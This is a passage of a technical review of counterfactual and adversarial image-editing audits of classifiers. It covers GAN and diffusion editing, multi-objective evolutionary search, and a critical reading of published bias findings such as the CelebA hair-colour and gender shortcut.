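A search that isn't limited to a list of named edits can reach whatever the generator can draw, including features that nobody thought to label, such as an overcast sky behind a cathedral. Named edits cover only what someone anticipated, so the auditor has to decide whether the wider coverage is worth the work of interpreting unnamed ones.

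### Earlier attribute attacks

An earlier paper by Liu, Kailkhura, Loveland and Han, *Generative counterfactual introspection for explainable deep learning* (2019), also tested a classifier by editing attributes with a GAN. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser cite it as using a similar architecture. They describe Liu and co-authors as holding a few variables fixed and searching for pictures that made a network fail, in order to study how well the training data represented each class. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser saw their own contribution as showing users which plausible changes would fool the classifier and when users should trust their own judgement over the classifier's. This may overstate the difference, since the 2019 paper's title also refers to counterfactuals and explanation.

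Two other works from 2019, *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* by Joshi and co-authors and *SemanticAdv* by Qiu and co-authors, approached the idea as a security problem. Both used attribute-editing generators to fool a classifier with recognisable changes instead of invisible noise. The editing step was therefore already established in 2020, and the founding papers added the search for a balance between realism, size and effect.

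### Diffusion models

Since then, GANs have lost their leading position in image editing, and Rasal and colleagues describe diffusion models as gradually replacing them. To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to photographs and teach a network to predict the noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture appears.

Editing an existing photograph takes an additional step called inversion, which works backwards from the photograph to a noisy picture from which the model would have produced it. The model then removes the noise with a different instruction, such as "glasses". The noisy picture preserves the layout of the original, and the instruction supplies the change.

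Rasal and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this procedure. An ordinary diffusion model has no compact code for high-level features such as a person's identity, and it tends to produce images that don't match the instruction. Guidance is the usual remedy for the second weakness. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the instruction and once without it, and multiplies the difference by a factor ω greater than 1. A larger ω makes the requested feature more likely to appear but changes more of the face.

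To soften this trade-off, they added an encoder that extracts a code for the high-level features and keeps it fixed during the edit. They tested it by adding or removing glasses on celebrity faces of 64 by 64 pixels. With ω = 2 and no code, a separate classifier detected the intended presence or absence of glasses with a score of 99.1 out of 100, and the perceptual distance between the original and edited faces was 0.171. Adding the code lowered the detection score slightly to 96.9 but reduced the distance to 0.096, so the edited face stayed much closer to the original person.

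Diffusion models generally produce more convincing pictures than GANs, and Rasal and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this. Their experiments on faces compare only versions of their own method, so they do not show how much replacing AttGAN with a diffusion model would improve an audit.

The main disadvantage of diffusion models is speed, because they need many passes to edit a face, while AttGAN needs only one pass through its decoder. Many explanation methods based on diffusion models are slower still, because they repeatedly calculate how the classifier's answer depends on every step of the process. Bender and colleagues found that three such methods produced 0.02 to 0.03 pictures per second on a powerful graphics processor, or one picture every half a minute to a minute. These methods also need the classifier's gradients, which an outside auditor does not have.

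### Autoencoders with separate directions

Bender and Morik proposed a faster method, DiDAE, in the 2026 workshop paper *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. Bender, Kunz and colleagues extended it later that year. Like AttGAN, it has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a large ready-made network that stays unchanged, such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. The decoder is a diffusion model that learns to turn the encoder's output back into a picture.

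Between the two is a dictionary, a set of directions in the space of codes. Ideally, each direction stands for one feature. To edit feature *k*, DiDAE moves the code *z* along the corresponding direction *v*ₖ:

*z*′ = *z* + (*c*′ₖ − *c*ₖ) *v*ₖ.

The number *c*ₖ measures how much of the feature the photograph has, and *c*′ₖ is the new amount. In the extended version, *c*′ₖ is the highest or lowest amount found in a set of real pictures. This keeps that one feature within the range found in the data, though the combination of features may still be unrealistic. The decoder then generates the edited picture, taking its pose, layout and texture from an inversion of the original photograph.

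There are three ways to build the dictionary. If the pictures have attribute labels, a formula finds a set of perpendicular directions that match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting edits have names, but they cover only the same limited set of attributes as AttGAN's. Without labels, another formula finds the directions in which the codes vary most, but these may not match anything a person would name. The third option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a much larger set of directions and describes each picture with only a few of them.

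Bender and colleagues tested DiDAE on a hair-colour classifier for CelebA. They had selected its training pictures so that gender predicted the hair label 98% of the time, which encouraged the classifier to rely on gender. The table compares DiDAE with three other diffusion methods. *Carry-over* is the share of edits that changed the answer without depending on one network's specific weights. *Diversity* measures how much two edits of the same photograph differ. *Gain* is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining with the edited pictures removed.

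| Method | Pictures per second | Carry-over | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder (DAE) | 15.6 | 53.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| FastDiME | 1.5 | 8.4% | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| SCE | 0.02 | 96.5% | 22.8% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 14.3 | 58.9% | 71.8% | 35.5% |

The abstract claims that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than the state of the art, meaning SCE (introduced by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues in 2025) and similar methods. DiDAE is no faster than the plain diffusion autoencoder, and the benchmark contains no GAN. Still, the speed affects what an auditor can attempt. Del Ser and colleagues' search evaluated 5,000 candidate edits for each anchor image. Generating that many faces would take about six minutes at DiDAE's rate and almost three days at SCE's.

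DiDAE's more important advantage is that it changes one feature at a time, so a reviewer can see whether changing gender alone is enough to change the classifier's answer about hair. The plain diffusion autoencoder makes the edit that changes the answer most directly. If the classifier relies on both hair and gender, that edit changes hair colour, gender and make-up together, and a second attempt produces the same edit.

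If the classifier gives equal weight to two features, changing only one may not change its answer, which is one reason DiDAE's edits succeed less often than SCE's. DiDAE also separates features imperfectly on faces. In one test, a person labelled each direction once as relevant or misleading, instead of having every edited picture checked separately. This made no difference on simple synthetic pictures, but on CelebA faces the gain from retraining fell from 32.7% to 20.9%. Bender and colleagues attribute the drop to directions that mix several features.

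### Beyond a fixed list

Large dictionaries of directions can allow a wider range of edits than AttGAN's limited set of attributes. Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, learned without labels, to examine a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. They first used the classifier's outputs on many pictures to estimate which directions it responds to. They then edited pictures along those directions, gave the results to the real classifier and counted how often its prediction changed. They also checked that each edit had changed the intended feature.

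The classifier responded to graffiti, as other researchers had already reported, and also to railway tracks, which was a new finding. Nobody had put either one on a list of attributes to test. The procedure requires the classifier's numerical outputs but not its gradients, so it would suit an auditor with the same access as in the founding papers.

Checking the estimated changes on generated pictures can rule out most of them. In a second test, on fireboats and lifeboats, Bender and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on jets of water. They initially estimated that the water-jet direction changed the classifier's answer for 444 pictures, and that a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" did so for 309. After they generated the pictures and ran the real classifier on them, 92 changes remained for the water jet and 4 for "hertfordshire".

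Somebody still has to work out what the learned directions mean. The one called "tracks" represents a view straight down a railway line, often with no railway car in sight, and the one called "bin" changes the body of the car. The edits are also less precise for images other than faces. Adding tracks, for example, often rearranged the whole scene. An auditor who replaces thirteen named attributes with thousands of learned directions is less likely to miss a weakness, but has more work to do before describing it.

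### Edits that leave misleading features alone

Some recent methods improve their pictures in a way that makes them less useful for an audit. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model and try to change only the features that determine the correct label. They train a network to split the classifier's internal representation of a picture into causal and spurious parts, and penalise edits that alter the spurious part. For a traffic sign classifier, they consider a change to the sign's message more informative than a change to its shape.

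They acknowledge that a classifier may rely on spurious features, but argue that changing these seldom gives a meaningful explanation. That is reasonable if the aim is to show someone what would turn a stop sign into a different sign, but it defeats the purpose of an audit like the one in 2020. To find out whether a gender classifier relies on hair colour, an auditor would change the hair colour and leave everything else as it was. A method that holds spurious features fixed would not make that edit.

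## Searching for edits that balance three objectives

A generator can produce endlessly many versions of one face by changing thirteen attributes, each by any amount. The founding papers use a search algorithm to choose among these versions.

### Three scores for each edit

Take an anchor image *x*, a change δ to its attribute vector, and the edited picture *x*′ that results. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser defined three scores, which the search tries to make as low as possible, and Del Ser and colleagues kept them in 2022:

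- f_gan = D(*x*) − D(*x*′), the discriminator's score for the anchor image minus its score for the edited picture;
- f_adv = ln P(original label), the logarithm of the probability that the audited classifier still gives *x*′ the label it gave *x*;
- f_att = ‖δ‖₂, the length of the change to the attribute vector.

The first score, f_gan, measures how much less realistic the edited picture is than the real photograph, according to the discriminator. It is negative if the discriminator rates the edited picture as more realistic. In their plots, Del Ser and colleagues treat an edit as plausible if f_gan is at most 0.5. Their formula correctly favours convincing pictures, but they write in one place that the search *maximises* the distance between real and fake examples, which would favour the least convincing ones.

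The papers define the second score in words, as the negative cross-entropy of the classifier's output. Cross-entropy for a label with probability P is −ln P, so the score is ln P. The papers do not specify the label, but it has to be the original one for a lower score to mean a more confused classifier. The score is 0 when the classifier is certain of the original label, −0.69 at a probability of 50%, where a two-class classifier changes its answer, and −4.61 at 1%. The score has no lower limit, so the search can keep lowering it after the label has changed.

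### Four edits to one face

Suppose the anchor image shows the bearded, dark-haired man from the earlier example, and the search has tried four edits. All the numbers are invented.

| Edit | Change | P(male) | f_gan | f_adv | f_att |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blond hair up by 0.8 | 20% | 0.10 | −1.61 | 0.8 |
| B | Blond hair up by 0.3 | 70% | −0.05 | −0.36 | 0.3 |
| C | Glasses added | 25% | 0.30 | −1.39 | 1.0 |
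| D | Five attributes switched | 2% | 1.40 | −3.91 | 2.2 |

One edit *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A dominates C because it looks more real, confuses the classifier more and changes less. This is the only case of dominance in the table. B looks the most real and is the shortest edit, but the classifier still labels it "male". D confuses the classifier most but is a long edit and looks the least real. A lies between them. A, B and D therefore form the Pareto front, and the search would discard C.

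Dominance depends only on which of two scores is smaller, so their units do not matter. The front would be the same if the search used the probability instead of its logarithm.

In this example, the four edits rank in the same order by realism and by length, so leaving out either score would not change the front. Using both scores matters when a longer edit looks more real than a shorter one. For example, blond hair may look more natural if the edit also lowers the black hair attribute, which makes the edit longer. Neither version then dominates the other, so an auditor sees both.

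The unedited picture is always on the front, because every other candidate has a longer edit. Some edits that are too weak to change the classifier's answer, like B, are also on the front. A reviewer who looks through the front will therefore find many pictures that show no failure.

### Why not add the scores up?

A simpler approach would be to give each score a weight, add the three together and look for the edit with the lowest total. The winner then depends on the weights:

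| Weights for f_gan, f_adv, f_att | Total for A | Total for B | Total for D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.71 | −0.11 | −0.31 | A |
| 1, 2, 1 | −2.32 | −0.47 | −4.22 | D |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 4.09 | B |

The task has no set rule for how many points of discriminator score to trade for one unit of edit length. An auditor who picks weights therefore chooses among A, B and D before seeing any of them, and someone who reads only the result can't tell that there was a choice. Srinivas and Deb (1994) raised this objection to weighted sums in general, because the solution depends largely on the weights. A solution that suits one designer may not suit another, so it helps to know the alternatives.

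Trying many sets of weights can still miss edits on the front. For example, a fifth edit, E, might score 0.05, −0.60 and 0.6. None of the others dominates it, so it belongs on the front. But each of its scores is worse than the average of A's and B's, so either A or B will have a lower weighted sum than E for any positive weights, and E will never be selected.

Unlike a single best edit, a front also shows patterns across edits. Del Ser and colleagues point out that an auditor can see, for instance, which attributes change most in the part of the front where the classifier is most confused.

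### From random edits to a front

The published procedure starts with a trained GAN and a set of random changes to the attribute vector. It repeatedly makes new changes from the old ones, scores them, ranks them by dominance and keeps the best. At the end, it discards every dominated change and generates images for the rest.

In 2022, Del Ser and colleagues ran this loop with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm designed to find a whole front in one run. Deb, Pratap and colleagues described the algorithm in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). For one anchor image, the search works as follows.

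**Starting population.** The algorithm draws 100 changes at random and scores the face that each one produces.

To choose each of the two parents, the algorithm picks two members of the population at random and keeps the better one.

**Crossover** mixes the two parents number by number with a probability of 0.9. A child may get a hair change close to one parent's and a glasses change close to the other's.

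**Mutation.** Each number then has a 1 in *N* chance of a random shift, where *N* is the length of the vector. With thirteen attributes, this alters one number per child on average. Most shifts are small, and with the 2022 settings about half are less than 4% of the largest shift allowed.

**Sorting.** Once there are 100 children, the algorithm pools them with their 100 parents. The members that no other member dominates form the first front. After setting these aside, the algorithm forms the second front from the members that no other remaining member dominates, and so on. In the example, A, B, D and E are in the first front and C is in the second.

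Of the 200 candidates, 100 survive into the next population. The algorithm adds whole fronts in order, starting with the first, until it reaches one that does not fit. It fills the remaining places with the members of that front that have the most distinctive scores.

Deb and colleagues measured distinctiveness by *crowding distance*. For each score, the algorithm sorts the members of a front and measures the gap between each member's two neighbours as a share of the full range. It then adds the gaps for the three scores. Members at either end of any of the sorted lists get an infinite distance, so the algorithm always keeps them. In the example, B and D are at the ends. A has a crowding distance of 2.71, and E, which lies close to both A and B, has 0.72, so the algorithm would drop E if there were room for only three of the four.

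Parent edits compete with their children, so a good edit isn't lost just because its children are worse. Deb and colleagues call this elitism and cite earlier findings that it speeds up genetic algorithms considerably.

Del Ser and colleagues ran 50 generations of 100 edits, or 5,000 evaluations for each anchor image.

The papers' description of the search doesn't give the limits on δ, which could affect the pictures. Their formula sets no limits, but the software must have had them, because a computer can't draw numbers uniformly from an unlimited range and the mutation step needs a largest allowed shift. If each of the thirteen changes could lie between −1 and 1, a random starting edit would have a length of about 2, nearly as long as D. The search would then begin with heavily altered faces and have to work back to small edits.

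In *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020) addressed a similar problem by adding the unedited picture to the random starting population. This gave the search one end of the front from the start.

### Weaknesses missing from the front

Edit C scores poorly, but it may be an important finding because it shows that adding glasses makes the classifier call this man a woman. The search discards it because dyeing the man's hair has a stronger effect for a smaller change. An auditor who sees only blond men on the front might conclude that glasses do not cause errors.

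The crowding distance does not prevent this, because it compares scores and ignores what the edits change. Two pictures can look almost the same but have quite different scores, as Del Ser and colleagues noticed in their footwear audit. In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish covering the trade-offs among several goals from finding candidates that behave differently. For the second purpose they describe *quality-diversity* methods, which divide candidates into types and keep the best of each. A face audit could group edits by the attribute they change most. A would then be the best hair edit and C the best glasses edit, and the reviewer would see both.

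### The particle swarm of 2020

The 2020 audit used a different search algorithm, a particle swarm method called SMPSO. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser chose it after comparing it with NSGA-II and GDE3, which makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two members of the population to a third. All three came from jMetalPy, a software library that Del Ser had helped to write.

In a particle swarm, each candidate is a point that moves through the space of possible edits. Its velocity at each step is the sum of three parts:

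*v* ← *w* · *v* + C₁ · r₁ · (own best − *x*) + C₂ · r₂ · (leader − *x*).

Here *x* is the particle's current position. The first term continues its previous movement, the second pulls it towards the best position it has found, and the third pulls it towards a leader, a good position that some member of the swarm has found. The factors r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, while *w*, C₁ and C₂ set the strength of each term. If a particle has a low value for blond hair and its leader has a high one, the particle's value will probably rise at its next position.

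With three objectives, the swarm has no single best position to follow. SMPSO keeps an archive of positions that no other position dominates. It chooses a leader by drawing two of them and taking the one with the larger crowding distance, which attracts the swarm to thinly covered parts of the front.

In *SMPSO*, Nebro, Durillo and colleagues found that particles in earlier swarms moved too fast, so they added a speed limit. On one test problem, a variable limited to values between −5 and 5 reached velocities above 20, so the particle kept hitting the limits of its range and made little progress. SMPSO allows a variable to move by at most half its range in one step. They tested it against five other algorithms, including NSGA-II, on twelve standard problems with 25,000 evaluations each, and it had the best overall result on eight. Those problems had two objectives and known solutions, so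 the result is only weak evidence of how SMPSO would perform in an audit that has three objectives and scores every candidate with a neural network.

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser therefore ran their own comparison. They tried many settings for each algorithm, running every combination ten times on each of five randomly chosen faces. They got the best results from SMPSO with 100 particles, an archive of 100 positions and a mutation probability of 0.1, but did not publish the scores.

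Two years later, Del Ser and colleagues used NSGA-II without saying why they had dropped SMPSO. Their settings for crossover, mutation and population size matched those Nebro and colleagues used for NSGA-II in 2009, which suggests they took standard values instead of tuning the algorithm for each audit.

### Hypervolume, and a reference point that cannot work

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser compared the algorithms using *hypervolume*, which expresses the quality of a whole front as one number. Calculating it requires a reference point that is worse than the edits on every score. Each edit defines a box with the edit's scores at one corner and the reference point at the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the total volume inside the boxes, counting any overlap once.

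For the invented edits, a suitable reference point would be (2, 0, 3), in the order f_gan, f_adv, f_att. The box for A measures 1.90 by 1.61 by 2.20, so its volume is 6.73. Adding B and D raises the total to 8.32. Adding C changes nothing, because its box lies inside A's. A front therefore has a larger hypervolume if its edits score better or cover more of the possible trade-offs.

The 2020 paper gives the reference point as (0, −3, 0). Lower scores are better, so an edit can add to the hypervolume only if all its scores are below these values. The edit's length would have to be less than 0, which is impossible. Every front would therefore have a hypervolume of zero, and the comparison could not have produced a winner.

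Reordering the three numbers does not help, because none of them is above zero. Reversing all the signs, so that higher is better, does not help either, because lengths would then be negative or zero and the reference point would have to lie below them instead of at 0. A reference point should be at the opposite extreme from an ideal edit, but the printed values look more like the ideal edit itself, with no loss of realism, a probability of only 5% for the original label and no change to the attributes.

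Perhaps the paper misprints the point, or the software used another convention. Either way, readers can't check the comparison and have to trust the authors on the choice of SMPSO. The edits that the audit found are still valid. If the classifier labels a blond version of a man "female", that error is real whichever algorithm found it. But a different algorithm might have found edits that the audit missed.

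### The case for evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms and particle swarms need only each candidate's scores, not gradients, so they suit an outside auditor. They also work if the audited classifier is not a neural network and has no gradients. Dong and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for using evolution to test AI systems. Another is that a population can hold many trade-offs at once, so nobody has to weight the objectives in advance.

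Researchers have used multi-objective search on related problems for the same reasons. Dandl and co-authors (2020) applied it to counterfactual explanations for tabular data. Suzuki and colleagues applied it to adversarial noise, in what they believed was the first such attempt. In one experiment, they looked for changes to a small picture of a frog that altered few pixels, and only slightly. The classifier had labeled the original a frog with 99% confidence. The search found a range of altered pictures that the classifier got wrong, whereas a single-objective attack would have returned only one of them. They ranged from some with about 15 strongly altered pixels to others with more than 400 faintly altered ones.

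*Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) compared five evolutionary attacks that alter image pixels, testing them on five classifiers. The single-objective version was the fastest, but a multi-objective version based on NSGA-II consistently found attacks that changed the image less.

### A test on generated digits and objects

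Evolutionary search might still do no better than a simpler method that also works without gradients. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) compares the two. Its evolutionary search looks for latent codes from which a GAN generates images that the classifier gets wrong. Unlike the founding audits, it has a single objective and no anchor image.

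They used two GANs that each take a class name and a code. One generates handwritten digits from codes of 100 numbers. The other generates small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from codes of 80 numbers. The audited classifiers were over 99% accurate on digits and 94.4% accurate on objects.

A genetic algorithm started from random codes and evolved them for 400 generations, with 30 runs for each class. Nesmachnow and Toutouh tried two objectives, both to be maximised. The first,

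f₁ = 1 − (highest probability),

rewards pictures that leave the classifier unsure. The second,

f₂ = 1 − (highest probability − second highest) + 1 − (probability of the requested class),

rewards a close call between two classes together with a low probability for the class that the GAN was asked to draw. It is a weighted sum with equal weights, and it has an odd consequence. If the classifier is completely certain of a wrong answer, the picture scores 1. If it is split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one, the picture scores 1.5. So f₂ can prefer hesitation to a confident mistake.

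They counted every picture generated during the search that the classifier did not assign to the requested class:

| Search | Digits | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with f₁ | 359,572 (24%) | 2,321,268 (58%) |
| Evolution with f₂ | 523,273 (35%) | 2,990,348 (75%) |
| Local search with f₂ | 410,017 | 2,193,465 |

Some classes were much easier to attack than others. With f₂, the search found 108,399 misclassified 3s but only 1,698 misclassified 9s. When the classifier misclassified a 3 with more than 90% confidence, it usually labeled it a 9.

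The local search changes one code at a time by random steps and restarts from a new code after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. With the same number of evaluations as the genetic algorithm, it found fewer errors in every class. Nesmachnow and Toutouh report margins of 21.64% for digits and 26.65% for objects, but they divided the difference by the genetic algorithm's total. Relative to the local search's total, the usual baseline for an improvement, the genetic algorithm found 27.6% more errors on digits and 36.3% more on objects.

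This is a real advantage, but the simple method found about three quarters as many errors. The counts are also a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses either method uncovered. In a genetic algorithm, children resemble their parents, so once the search has found one misclassified 3, it will probably produce many similar ones. For the same reason, 35% and 75% are not estimates of how often the classifiers fail in ordinary use.

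It is also unclear how many of the errors are genuine. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the generated images were of high quality and that people could classify them correctly, but they describe no test with people, and there were well over a million images. Neither objective includes a realism score. Repeated mutation can also move a code far from the random codes on which the GAN was trained, and nothing in the search limits that distance. If the GAN is asked for a 3 but draws something like a 9, the classifier's answer of "9" is correct and not a genuine error.

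In an earlier study, *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Clare and Correia (2023) also evolved codes for handwritten digits, but used only the discriminator to guide the search. They looked for pictures that the discriminator had difficulty distinguishing from real ones, then checked which of these the classifier got wrong. On average, about 616 of the 40,000 pictures in a full set of runs passed both tests, and 82% of those also fooled a second classifier. However, some of the pictures that passed the discriminator's test showed only noise, and others showed the wrong digit, though Clare and Correia believed that such cases were rare.

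Nesmachnow and Toutouh present their results as an improvement on Clare and Correia's study, which they say achieved success rates of 25–30% on pictures of clothing and objects. Clare and Correia tested only digits, so that comparison has no basis.

### When a simpler search would do

The face audits search over thirteen numbers, compared with 80 or 100 in Nesmachnow and Toutouh's experiments and 3,072 in Suzuki and colleagues' picture of a frog. With so few, an auditor may not need evolutionary search. If each attribute is either switched or left alone, there are 377 ways to change one, two or three of the thirteen. Trying them all would take less than a tenth of the 5,000 evaluations used in 2022. The auditor would also know the result for every attribute, including those that a Pareto front can hide, like the glasses in edit C.

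A systematic check of this kind misses partial changes, such as hair that is only slightly blonder, and combinations of four or more attributes. Evolutionary search can find both, but the 2020 comparison included only population-based algorithms, so it does not show how much they add to a systematic check.

The number of queries matters most to an outside auditor, because a commercial service may charge for each query or limit how many a customer can make. At 5,000 queries per face, auditing a hundred faces takes half a million queries. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser hoped to find a more efficient method, and proposed using reinforcement learning to learn how attribute changes affect the three scores.

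Gradients are another option, even without access to the classifier's weights. The auditor has the GAN, so the gradients for realism and length are available. To estimate the classifier's gradient, the auditor can change each of the thirteen numbers slightly and record how the probability changes. Each step takes fourteen queries, including one for the starting point, so 5,000 queries would allow about 350 steps, or only about 50 with a code of 100 numbers. Each run produces one edit, so the auditor would have to repeat the search with different weights on the objectives to get several trade-offs, and would still miss edits like E.

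If the auditor does have the weights, as developers testing their own classifier do, one backward pass through the classifier and the generator gives the gradient for all the numbers at once. Nesmachnow and Toutouh object that gradient search depends on its starting point and can get stuck at an edit that no small step improves, but they did not compare it with their own method. Dong and colleagues describe *memetic* algorithms, which combine the two approaches by using gradients to improve individual candidates and a population to preserve the range of trade-offs.

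## What the published audits found and whether they show bias

The search produces a set of edited pictures, and a person must then work out what they reveal about the classifier. In both founding papers, the researchers looked through the pictures, compared them with the training data and concluded that the method can uncover hidden bias. Their observations are interesting, but the researchers needed more support to infer bias from the edited pictures.

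### Blond men and dark-haired women

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser first audited a gender classifier trained on the whole CelebA training set. When the search started from a man's photograph, it repeatedly turned his hair blond, and the classifier's answer moved towards "female". When it started from a woman's, it darkened her hair, and the answer moved towards "male". They illustrate this with one man and one woman, printing every tenth picture from each front, and report the same pattern in many other test images. They do not say how many faces they examined, how many changed label or how far the probability moved on average.

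They also noticed that women's faces generally needed larger edits than men's. When they plotted the probability of "male" and the realism score f_gan on the same axes, the most convincing picture tended to lie where the two curves crossed. This is probably a coincidence of how the scores are scaled, because one curve is a probability and the other is a difference between discriminator scores. Doubling all the discriminator's scores would move the crossing without changing how the discriminator ranks the pictures.

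Hair colour is a likely shortcut for a classifier trained on CelebA. Sagawa and co-authors (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give these counts for the 162,770 pictures in the standard training set:

| | Blond | Not blond |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 |

About 24% of the women are blond, but only 2% of the men. Women make up 58% of all the pictures, 94% of the blond ones and 52% of the rest. For a classifier that had learned these proportions, blond hair would be strong evidence for "female", while any other colour would be almost no evidence either way. Darkening a blond woman's hair would then remove a reason to predict "female" without adding a reason to predict "male", which would fit the observation that women needed larger edits.

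### Retraining without blond women

A correlation in the training data does not prove that the classifier uses it. To test this, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser removed every image of a blond woman from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the audit. If the classifier had learned to associate blond hair with "female" from those images, blond hair should have less effect in the second audit.

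They report that the effect weakened but give no figure. For the man in their second illustration, the probability of "male" now "plummets even if the hair is not blonde", although blond versions of him still appear eventually. For the woman, the search relied more on other attributes, such as her bangs and age. Hair colour still seemed to influence her results, but less clearly than before. The evidence again consists of one man and one woman.

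The retraining also reversed the correlation instead of just removing it, because with the blond women gone, everyone still labelled blond in the training data was a man. A classifier that relied on hair colour should have started to treat blond hair as evidence for "male", and a search trying to push a man towards "female" should have avoided it. Yet the search still produced blond men, and the experiment cannot distinguish between several possible explanations. The classifier may have been responding to something that AttGAN adds along with blond hair, such as length or make-up. Enough light-haired women without the "blond" label may have remained in the data to preserve the link between light hair and "female". Or the blond versions may have been on the front because they looked realistic.

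It also lacks a control. By the counts above, removing blond women takes away almost a quarter of all the women and lowers women's share of the data from 58% to 51%, which alone might make a classifier more likely to predict "male". Removing the same number of women at random would show how much of the change comes from having fewer women and how much from having no blond ones. Each version also needs several training runs, because networks trained on identical data differ somewhat if they start from different random weights.

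The search started afresh for the retrained classifier, so the two audits produced different pictures. The simplest improvement would have been to show both classifiers the same hundred pictures of men edited to have blond hair, which would have taken almost no extra work. The difference between the two average probabilities would then have measured how much retraining changed the classifier's response to these pictures.

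### Six audits in 2022

Del Ser and colleagues drew one anchor image at random for each of their six audits. The image counts in the table cover both training and test images, except the ImageNet count, which covers only training images.

| Task | Pictures | Accuracy | Anchor image | What the edits did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe or other footwear | 300 | 94% | A man's shoe | Made it lighter, kept its shape |
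| Man or woman | 900 | 98% | A man's face | Added long blond hair, glasses and a smile |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1,281,167 | 75% | A fiddler crab, with pyjamas as the target | Gave it the colours of pyjamas |
| Chair or Xbox (3D) | 600 | 96% | A chair | Made the middle denser |
| Cathedral or office | 540 | 98% | A cathedral | Whitened the background |
| Handwritten digits | 9,000 | 96% | A 4 | Left strokes incomplete |

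Four of the six classifiers had fewer than 1,000 pictures each. With a fifth held back for testing, each had between 240 and 720 for training. Del Ser and colleagues chose accurate classifiers so that readers would not blame the failures on poor training, but the footwear classifier's 94% accuracy is a rough estimate because it rests on three or four mistakes in 60 test pictures. They did not compare their search with any other method of finding counterfactuals, so the results do not show whether a simpler method would have found the same things.

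The shoe audit used BicycleGAN, which translates one kind of image into another. Its Edges2Shoes version turns an outline drawing into a photograph of a shoe, and a latent code determines the colours and materials. All eight edited shoes that the researchers printed have the same shape and differ in colour. From this they concluded that the classifier is very sensitive to colour, and that shape matters so much that the search had to preserve it. The conclusion about colour may be right, but the one about shape does not follow, because a generator that fills in a fixed outline can change the shape very little.

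In the face audit, the anchor image shows the actor Viggo Mortensen, and the edited versions have blond hair, glasses or a smile, alone or together. To explain these edits, Del Ser and colleagues counted the same features in the classifier's training pictures. Glasses were more common on men, but most people who combined glasses with blond hair and a smile were women. The researchers took this as the reason the search added glasses to make the classifier label a man as female.

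A simpler explanation is that the glasses may be on the Pareto front because the discriminator scored them highly, since an edit can reach the front on realism alone. The researchers also observed that glasses and smiles went with high realism, while long blond hair went with the strongest shift towards "female". Finding a feature on the front therefore does not show that it influences the classifier. One could test this by removing the glasses from each edited face, leaving the blond hair and the smile, and checking whether the probability changes.

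For the crab, no picture on the Pareto front was both strongly adversarial and clearly plausible. The realistic ones kept parts of the crab, such as its legs. Some of the others resembled pyjamas only in their green, blue or light brown colours. One would hope for this result from a classifier that separates crabs from pyjamas, but it is weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have needed more than 5,000 attempts or the generator may be unable to draw anything convincing between the two.

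Del Ser and colleagues struggled to explain why the classifier labelled the edited chairs as an Xbox. A heatmap of the parts that most affected its output highlighted the backrest, an upright rectangular block. (The heatmap requires the network's gradients, so an outside auditor could not have made it.) The researchers suspected that the cause was a lack of scale information. The dataset resizes every object to fit the same space, so the classifier cannot use size to distinguish a chair from a much smaller games console. A developer could test this by restoring the original sizes and retraining the classifier.

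The edits to the cathedral image left the building almost unchanged and turned the background white. No cathedral in the training data stood under a completely overcast sky. This is probably the most useful of the six findings, because anyone can check it with photographs of real cathedrals on grey days. The researchers did not report doing so. They write that the edit can completely fool the classifier but is not guaranteed to.

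**Digits.** Most of the edited 4s had missing strokes, and some resembled an 8. The researchers attributed this to the training data, in which nearly all the digits are complete. They then added a class of partly erased digits, expecting this to leave fewer ways to fool the classifier by erasing strokes, and ran the audit again. The new edits were plausible by the standard of the enlarged dataset but no longer looked like digits.

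They took this as confirmation, but by the rerun the classifier had learned about broken digits and the plausibility measure had also come to accept them. It is therefore unclear whether the classifier became more robust or the plausibility measure simply allowed the search to produce scribbles. Testing the old and new classifiers on the same set of broken digits would have answered the question.

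Brightness or colour came up in the audits of shoes, faces and cathedrals, and all three classifiers consist of two convolutional layers with filters of 3 by 3 pixels, followed directly by the output unit. If the filters move one pixel at a time, each input to the output unit depends on a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels. Such a network can detect how light or dark each part of a picture is, but has little ability to recognise a whole face or spire. This design may explain the classifiers' sensitivity to brightness, which a larger network trained on more pictures might not share.

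### From an edit to a bias

Both papers reason in roughly the same way when they move from a picture to a claim about bias:

1. The edit changed the classifier's output.
2. The edit changed only the named feature.
3. The edited picture is realistic.
4. Therefore, the classifier relies on that feature.

**Did the edit change the output?** To measure the effect of blond hair, an auditor has to compare the classifier's output for the edited face with its output for the same face rebuilt by AttGAN without the edit. The original photograph is the wrong baseline because AttGAN never reproduces a photograph perfectly, so rebuilding the face may already change the probability. Neither founding paper reports the output for the rebuilt face.

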